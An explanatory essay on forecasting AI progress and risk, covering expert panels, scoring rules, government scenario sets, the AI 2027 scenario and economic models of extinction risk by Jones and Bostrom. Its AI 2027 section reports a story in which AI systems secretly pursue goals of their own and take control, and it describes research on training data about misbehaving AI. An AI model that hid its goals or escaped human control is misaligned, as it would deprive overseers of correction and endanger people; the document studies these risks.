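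Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff expected AI to become capable much sooner than American workers did. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Better evidence about capabilities might therefore settle much of the argument about jobs. It would do less to settle the argument about extinction, because the two sides in Rosenberg's project already agreed that very capable AI was likely.

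### A panel that answers repeatedly

A single tournament quickly goes out of date, so the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, which regularly puts new questions to the same experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of them too. Portfolio.hu reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

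In spring 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 was only about 40% (80% × 50%), rather than 50%.

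The superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts', although in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts about AI progress. Both groups' dates may still be too late. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

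Forecasters also overestimate some things. In a survey of predictions for 2025, which looked only one year ahead, the combined forecast was too high on how much the public would care about AI, too low on AI companies' revenue and about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The panel's results are also easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its first results, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter correctly objected that the experts had forecast other people's opinions rather than events. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. An expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

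### Do exact numbers carry information?

Experts' answers depend so much on wording that it is unclear whether the difference between 62% and 65% matters. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They used 888,328 forecasts about world politics from the tournament in which Tetlock's team had first identified superforecasters. They rounded each forecast to match the categories intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" or "very unlikely", and compared the scores before and after.

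Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell the most. A forecaster who says 62% often knows something that the word "likely" leaves out. The result held for different scoring rules and didn't depend only on extreme forecasts or on those made shortly before the outcome was known.

But most of the questions resolved within about a year and the forecasters had regular feedback on their scores, neither of which is true of forecasts for 2060. Exactness matters most for small probabilities, where it is also hardest to test. The tournament's 0.38% and 3% would both fall in the lowest category, "very unlikely" or "remote", although one is about eight times the other. Brier scores would barely separate them either, since they hardly penalise errors in small probabilities. Friedman's study is therefore a good reason to ask experts for numbers instead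 of words, but it doesn't show that the difference between 0.38% and 3% reflects knowledge.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a forecast if they will never learn the result. A distant reward adds little incentive, because at 5% interest, $100 promised for 2060 is worth about $19 today, and $100 promised for 2100 is worth less than $3. Anyone who correctly bet on human extinction would not be alive to collect the winnings.

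In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other. Once both groups have answered, each person earns more the closer she came to the other group's median forecast. If she thinks the other group is careful and has seen the same evidence, her best guess at its median is her own honest estimate. On questions that did resolve, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for getting the outcome right.

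Reciprocal scoring works less well when a forecaster knows or believes something the others don't. Suppose she has good evidence that a risk is 10%, but expects the other group to say 2%. She will earn most by writing 2%, and the organisers will never hear about her evidence. The two groups could also settle on a number simply because it is well known, such as the 5% from the AI Impacts surveys. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised them for that even if they were right about AI.

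In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec suggested a scoring method that gives unpopular opinions a better chance of being rewarded. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a bonus. For example, if a panel predicts that 15% of its members will say a risk is above 10%, and 30% say so, those 30% earn the bonus. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large panel, people score best by answering honestly when they expect everyone else to do so.

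Both methods reward people for how their answers compare with other people's, so neither can correct an error that the whole panel shares. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated AI progress, giving less than a 10% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If the question had been about 2100, a panel judged by reciprocal scoring could have earned its full reward for the same mistake.

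## Scenarios, with and without probabilities

Scenario planners describe several futures in enough detail for an organisation to ask whether its present plans would work in each one. They try to do this without relying on probabilities, which surveys and tournaments are meant to improve.

### How to build a set

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the British government used a common method to develop its AI scenarios. In 2023, officials and more than 70 experts picked five uncertainties that were both important and hard to resolve: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. They described two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked every extreme against every other and threw out inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. The experts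 voted for the five they thought most varied and informative, and officials wrote a story for each.

The 2026 edition separates the effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, and scores each of the six uncertainties from 1 to 5. In the two scenarios below, a high security score means AI does what people intend and causes less harm.

| | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 5 |
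| Spread of access | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 4 |
| Job losses | 1 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 1 |

An official planning to retrain office workers could test her scheme against both scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI mainly replaces junior staff in a few industries, so she could help them move into other office jobs. In Take-Off, AI threatens every office job, and only half of the people it replaces find new work. She would see that her scheme depends on other office jobs being available, and could decide now what to do if they aren't.

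Scenario writers' own theories affect which combinations of assumptions they judge consistent. The British scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, though the Government Office for Science accepts that laws, habits and costs could keep use low. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly that combination of very capable AI and slow adoption, and an official who agrees with them would have to add a scenario for it.

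### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to work out how a nuclear war might start and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no past cases to count. In his 1967 book with Wiener, he described a "surprise-free" future, in which existing trends continued, and then a set of variations on it.

Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell, whose managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. In the early 1970s his team asked why exporting countries would keep pumping more oil when some of them already earned more than they could spend. One of its scenarios described what would happen if they didn't. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack later wrote that Shell had reacted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about such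 a shock. Planners still copy Shell; CFG, a European think tank, names Shell's scenarios and those used in climate research among the models for its own AI scenarios.

But the Shell story comes from the man who ran the exercise, and nobody knows how the managers would have reacted without it. Companies also have little reason to publicise scenarios that didn't help.

Experiments give some support to the method. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that management students who worked through a full scenario exercise were less swayed by how a problem was worded. But a classroom exercise can't show whether the method helps a company make better decisions over twenty years.

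In an experiment Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts on Canada and Japan thought through several ways each country's future might go. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to most of the outcomes, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected. Scenarios can therefore help a manager who is too sure of one future, but they may make a careful forecaster's probabilities worse.

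### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists have long argued about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its experts called them all equally sound and refused to say how likely each was. The next year, the IPCC used them to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100.

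The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature* in 2001. He thought that without probabilities officials couldn't judge how serious the danger was, and that if experts didn't supply any, users would make up their own. Those users' estimates could differ. A planner who treats every temperature in the IPCC's range as equally likely gets an 18% chance of more than 5°C. A planner who thinks the middle of the range is most likely, with the chance falling in a straight line towards each end, gets 7%. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon published a calculation that weighted the scenarios equally and gave a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C.

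Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments, which are impossible with history. Each future also depends on a long series of choices, so nobody can vary population, income and technology independently. They feared that experts' guesses would look like scientific findings.

The lack of repeated experiments wouldn't trouble a Bayesian, who can hold a degree of belief about a single event. Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices is harder to answer. Their view is largely right for a minister deciding whether to tax carbon, who needs to know what emissions would be with and without the tax. Schneider's is right for an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, who can't change the world's emissions and needs to know how likely each path is.

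### How a high path became the expected one

Climate modellers later adopted four standard pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, leads to about 5°C of warming by 2100. Its developers had placed it near the top of the published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. But it was the only one of the four with emissions that high, and many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual", which most readers take to mean the expected future.

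Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that reaching RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. They wanted researchers to keep studying RCP8.5 but label it an unlikely worst case.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions between 2005 and 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still useful for studying risks up to 2050. This is a fair defence of using it over a few decades, but it gives little support to studies that used it to describe 2100, because the pathways differ most in the second half of the century.

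Schneider had predicted fairly well that readers would supply their own probabilities if the experts gave none. An exact number from 2001 might not have been reliable, though, because it would have depended on how fast solar power got cheaper, which energy modellers went on to misjudge badly. A rough label such as "unlikely without a huge return to coal" would have prevented most of the confusion, and experts could have revised it as solar prices fell.

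### Why details persuade

A good scenario needs details, because a planner can't test a budget against "AI causes disruption". But every detail could turn out wrong, and the probabilities multiply as they do in Carlsmith's chain. A scenario with 20 details, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 12% chance of being right about all of them.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one it contains, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Others estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the two events together.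 The longer scenario cannot be more likely, since every future that fits it also fits the shorter one, but it can seem more likely because the invasion supplies a reason for the break.

Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy leads people to underestimate the chance of an event, while the conjunction effect leads them to overestimate the chance of a single route to it, because that route is easy to imagine. Suppose 100 different stories each have a 0.2% chance of coming true, at most one of them can happen, and all of them end with people losing control of AI. Each story is almost certainly wrong, but together they still give a 20% chance that people lose control of AI.

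### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is a single detailed story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. An imaginary American company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027, uses its AI to speed up its own research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other OpenBrain slows down in time for people to keep control.

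Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through a specific possibility, even an unlikely one. When the group began writing, the story's pace was close to the median forecast of Kokotajlo, the lead writer. By the time they published, he had moved his median to 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

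Kokotajlo had done well with this format before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says, with some exaggeration, that he got everything right in his 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*. He predicted that American limits on chip exports and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy would come later than they did, and the AI propaganda he expected largely failed to appear. The blog's writer also worked on *AI 2027*, and people remember the 2021 post because it did well. The post is encouraging evidence about Kokotajlo, but weaker evidence about detailed stories in general.

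### What does 65% mean?

Early in 2026 the group checked its predictions for the previous year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
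| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each numerical prediction in *AI 2027*, the group estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on pace. The overall estimate was about 65%. The scenario covers about 32 months from publication to superintelligence. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 49 months, which moves superintelligence from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so its own adjusted date is about a year later.

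By mid-2026 the group put the pace nearer 75%, but the method of averaging matters as much as that change. The 65% for 2025 is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75% for that year too, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. For the time horizon on coding tasks, the group found a pace of 66% against the graph it originally published and 104% against a corrected one. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts explains that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how large the speed-up was at the start, rather than how fast it was growing.

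A pace of 65% shows that the writers expected too much too soon and roughly by how much, which nobody could have worked out from a vaguer story. It doesn't mean that 65% of the story was right, and it doesn't measure calibration, since the story has no probabilities. The writers' critics rarely published anything that anyone could grade in the same way.

The grading is much less informative about the frightening part of the story. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, and the group admits that some described things that were already true. The claims that matter most are that, in 2027, AI research will accelerate out of control once AI does it, and the resulting systems will secretly have goals of their own. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also notes that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned", or has the goals its developers intended, until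 something goes seriously wrong. Even the simpler measures are getting harder to use. One version of the story's pace implies that by the end of 2026 AI will complete tasks about three working weeks long 80% of the time, far beyond the 16 hours that METR can reliably measure.

### Sets that run from slow to fast

Governments mostly use sets of scenarios instead. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. They describe four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and use METR's time horizons to make the differences concrete, starting from software tasks of a little over two hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, drew on their work.

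| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon up to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

In the scenario where progress stalls, AI can still manage only four-hour software tasks in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, and METR put its time horizon at more than five hours, so the 2030 figure was out of date before the paper appeared in February 2026. The slower scenario allows between four and five doublings by mid-2030, and METR's estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview already amounts to nearly three of them.

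This shows that a scenario can be graded even if nobody gave it a probability, and that planners should drop or rewrite one when its numbers prove wrong. The British set from June 2026 no longer includes a stall, and even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than today's. None of this rules out a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues say AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop, and most of the weaknesses they describe, such as trouble learning new skills after release, are unrelated to the length of coding tasks.

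Neither set of scenarios has probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues say the uncertainty is too great, though they report that the experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods outside the scope of its work. Schneider's objection applies to both sets. If a reader gives every scenario equal weight, the resulting probabilities depend only on how many scenarios of each kind the team wrote. The OECD set would imply a 50% chance that progress stalls or slows and a 25% chance that it accelerates. The British set, which has two slow futures and one fast one out of five, would imply 40% and 20%.

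The sets still let an official test her plans against several futures, while *AI 2027* offers only one, in which progress is fast. If she prepares only for rapid progress, she may spend heavily on a danger that arrives ten years later or not at all. Sarma and colleagues would have planners use forecasts, too, as material for scenarios to test plans against. *AI 2027* is more useful for finding out what someone believes about cause and effect, because each event has to lead to the next, and critics can say exactly which step they think is wrong.

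### Stories that change what they describe

A forecast can help to make itself true, as Moore's law did in the chip industry. From the 1990s, chip companies used the law to set shared research targets. A company that expected its rivals and suppliers to meet the next target had a strong reason to meet it too, so the law was accurate partly because people believed it.

*AI 2027* could help slow AI development or speed it up. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. The story shows a race with China ending in disaster, which might persuade a government to seek an agreement. But a reader who mainly notices that the winner gains enormous power might decide to go faster. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

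Like the energy forecasts, a warning about AI may look wrong because people acted on it. The Government Office for Science partly avoids this because its scenarios describe what ministers might face if the British government takes no new action. If ministers act and Take-Off never happens, the scenario won't have been wrong. People can judge such a warning by checking what it predicted would happen before anyone acted, such as how fast capabilities would grow, and asking whether the action could plausibly have prevented the outcome it warned of.

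A scenario about AI may also influence the AI itself, because companies train their models on text from the internet. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models on different amounts of writing about AI that behaves badly or well. Models trained on more writing about misbehaving AI misbehaved more often in tests, and extra writing about well-behaved AI sharply reduced the misbehaviour. These models were far smaller than today's best, and a single scenario is a tiny part of a large model's training text. The experiment suggests that companies should take care over what they train on, but it doesn't give people a good reason to stop writing warnings.

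## Weighing AI's risks and benefits with explicit probabilities

If scenarios have no probabilities attached, an official can't use them to work out how much growth to give up for safety, or how long to delay a technology. Several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have tried to answer these questions for AI by calculating expected values. Forecasters disagreed about the most important number, the chance that AI causes human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. Some of the expected-value results hardly depend on which estimate is used.

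### Growth against extinction

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society can use it for as long as it likes and then stop. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6. With growth of 10%, starting makes sense only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year.

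As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as before. At a risk of 1% a year, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

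| Yearly risk | γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | none | none |

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off. At γ = 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the advice from 40 years of very rapid growth to none. Forecasters' estimates differ by more than a factor of eight, so they can't settle a question that depends on a factor of two.

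His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. If it succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
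|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one. The model discounts future well-being by 1% a year, and a 1% yearly chance of dying adds another 1% to that discount. A life is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Even if nobody gets richer, a gamble that offers this gain is worth taking if the chance of losing everything is no more than about 25%.

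The gap between 0.38% and 3% changes the advice in only two of these twelve cases, when γ is 3 and AI doesn't lengthen lives. In the other ten, both estimates are below the limit. (The comparison is rough, since the tournament's figures cover the whole period to 2100 and the model's gamble happens at once.)

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 3 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to slightly below zero. The acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if lives stay the same length, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

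Neither model includes the option of making AI safer before people use it, and Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while the risk can still be reduced. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse, as many people do, should accept less risk than the table allows.

### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

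Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks what they should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. He estimates that spending around 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim they chose the right amount.

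The same steps work for any other probability.

| Chance of extinction | Value of removing it, per person | Per year over 20 years | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $500 | 0.6% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $38,000 | $1,900 | 2% |
| 1% | $100,000 | $5,000 | 6% |
| 3% (specialists) | $300,000 | $15,000 | 18% |

These are the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, but no available measure would do that. Suppose a government can buy a package of safety measures for $1,000 a person that removes a tenth of the risk. The package is worth $3,800 a person by the superforecasters' estimate and $30,000 by the specialists', so both groups should want it. It would break even at a risk of 0.1%. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worth $380 by the superforecasters' estimate and $3,000 by the specialists', so only the specialists should want it. Whether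 their disagreement about the risk affects the decision therefore depends on how well the measures work, which few people have tried to forecast.

In a fuller model, Jones assumes that half of a 1% risk can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

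These recommendations look much too high on his own figures. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first and most effective part of the spending wouldn't pay for itself. In the March 2025 draft, the model appears to include all ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk, but only one year's in calculating the cost.

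The simpler argument still holds despite this problem. It counts only people alive today, so people can accept it without caring about future generations. It gives a good reason to buy cheap, effective safety measures, but it doesn't show that there are enough of them to spend 5% of GDP on.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ageing. He looks only at the interests of people who are alive now, who on average have about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect to live around 1,400 years. In his simplest model the choice is between launching now and never launching. If p is the chance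 that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Since people could also wait and make AI safer first, Bostrom next works out the best time to launch. Waiting costs lives, because about 2.5% of people die each year in his model, but safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. The best delay in years is

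t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. If the part in square brackets is below 1, launching at once is best.

Rearranging the formula shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 19% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and about 3.4% if it cuts it by half each year. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so two people who agree about the pace of safety research but disagree about today's risk should wait for different lengths of time, then launch at the same level of risk. If both estimates of today's risk are already below the threshold, as 0.38% and 3% would be, both people should launch immediately.

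Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows the best delay when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | no delay | 6.7 years |
| Also, people are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

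Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but steady. A long delay is unnecessary if the research moves very fast and achieves little if it moves very slowly. Lifland's case for many years of slowdown fits this model only if he is right that the risk starts high and takes a long time to bring down.

The last major refinement lets the pace of safety research change over time. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, since they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. In one version, AGI is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again. The best pause before deployment is then about nine months if the starting risk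 is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, hurrying would often be best under the model, because the period of rapid safety progress would start sooner.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the 70% and 25% are assumptions, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction. If the burst of progress never comes, hurrying towards AGI gives up time that researchers could have used. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could drive development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

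### Objections to Bostrom's sum

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake, but in the paper he set that perspective aside for possible later work. Häggström suspects that readers will take the paper as a case for speed, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one point of view.

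He also doubts that the model is right about what living people want. He doesn't think the average person would accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI disaster, or even a 1% chance, in exchange for a thousand-year life. Many people care about their grandchildren's world or about humanity carrying on, which a count of their own years leaves out. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because young people who could wait also have parents who can't.

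How much people care about the distant future is partly a question of fact. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one defender of the paper cites falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This evidence is a fair reply to the claim that most people put future generations first, but it doesn't show that they would risk their own lives and their children's for a chance at a cure for ageing.

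Another reader of the paper argues that, by the same logic, people in the Middle Ages should have staked everyone's survival on any reasonable chance of immortality, since they also faced certain death. If they had, we might not be here.

The formula also implies that a launch would be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would still be slightly higher than it is now. Hardly anyone would agree, which suggests that adding up expected years misses something that matters even to people who care only about those now alive.

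Häggström's last objection is that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom answers a similar complaint in the comments by saying that a patient chooses whether to have surgery, but still benefits from someone working out the odds. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company acting on the result without asking the other people affected.

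### Companies can change the risk

Both authors put the risk of extinction into their models as either a fixed number or one that falls at a set rate. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), the risk instead depends on what AI companies choose. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the company down. When the same resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed and the risk rises.

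When enough companies compete, they race to build AGI even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Suppose two companies face a 30% chance of disaster whichever of them builds AGI. The winner gains $100 billion if all goes well, and a disaster costs each company the equivalent of $300 billion. The expected value of winning is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or minus $20 billion. The expected value of losing to the rival is minus $90 billion, because the loser suffers in the disaster too. Each company is therefore better off racing, although both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

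In this model, limiting companies' resources, for example by restricting computer chips, always slows AGI down but doesn't always make it safer. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that when there are few competitors, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as speed. A company can also make the whole race safer by convincingly committing to go slowly, since its rivals then have less reason to hurry. This gives Amodei a commercial reason to want common rules, in addition to any concern for the public.

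The model is theoretical and does not estimate how many companies would be too many. Other assumptions can also lead to different behaviour. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may make companies deploy AI too early, but may also make them wait so they can learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to themselves.

Still, the race model shows how a single figure such as 3% can mislead, because it already includes a guess about how companies and governments will behave. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5% if companies race and 1% if they agree on common rules, and that each is equally likely. Her overall forecast is 3%, so at $10 million a life, eliminating the risk would be worth $300,000 a person. But if a race were otherwise certain, an agreement on common rules would cut the risk by four percentage points, which is worth $400,000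 a person, and an official who knew only the 3% would undervalue it.

### Can unlikely extremes outweigh everything else?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that very unlikely disasters could dominate a cost-benefit calculation about climate change. His argument starts from the premise that people can learn little about extremes from limited data. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and a forecaster knows their average and how much they vary around it. The chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations worse than average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate both the average and the variation from ten observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, because she must allow for the possibility that outcomes vary more than she has seen.

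The effect on expected value depends on whether probabilities fall faster than losses grow. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The table shows what larger disasters add to that loss, depending on how much less likely each tenfold increase in damage is.

| Damage | 20 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
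| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $25 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | $12.5 million | $100 million | $800 million |

In the first column, the expected loss never exceeds $200 million, however far the table continues. In the other two it grows without limit, and in the last the rarest disasters add the most to it. We can't tell from data on ordinary accidents which column is right, because they differ on disasters too rare to have been observed. Weitzman proved a result he called the dismal theorem, which shows that if people also dislike extreme poverty strongly enough, the expected loss can be infinite, so society should pay almost anything to avoid a small chance of ruin.

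William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. But he replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which the probability of outcomes falls too slowly as they get more extreme, and their harm has no limit. He also thought its implications were implausible, since people would have to give up nearly everything to avoid any very unlikely catastrophe, such as a large asteroid impact.

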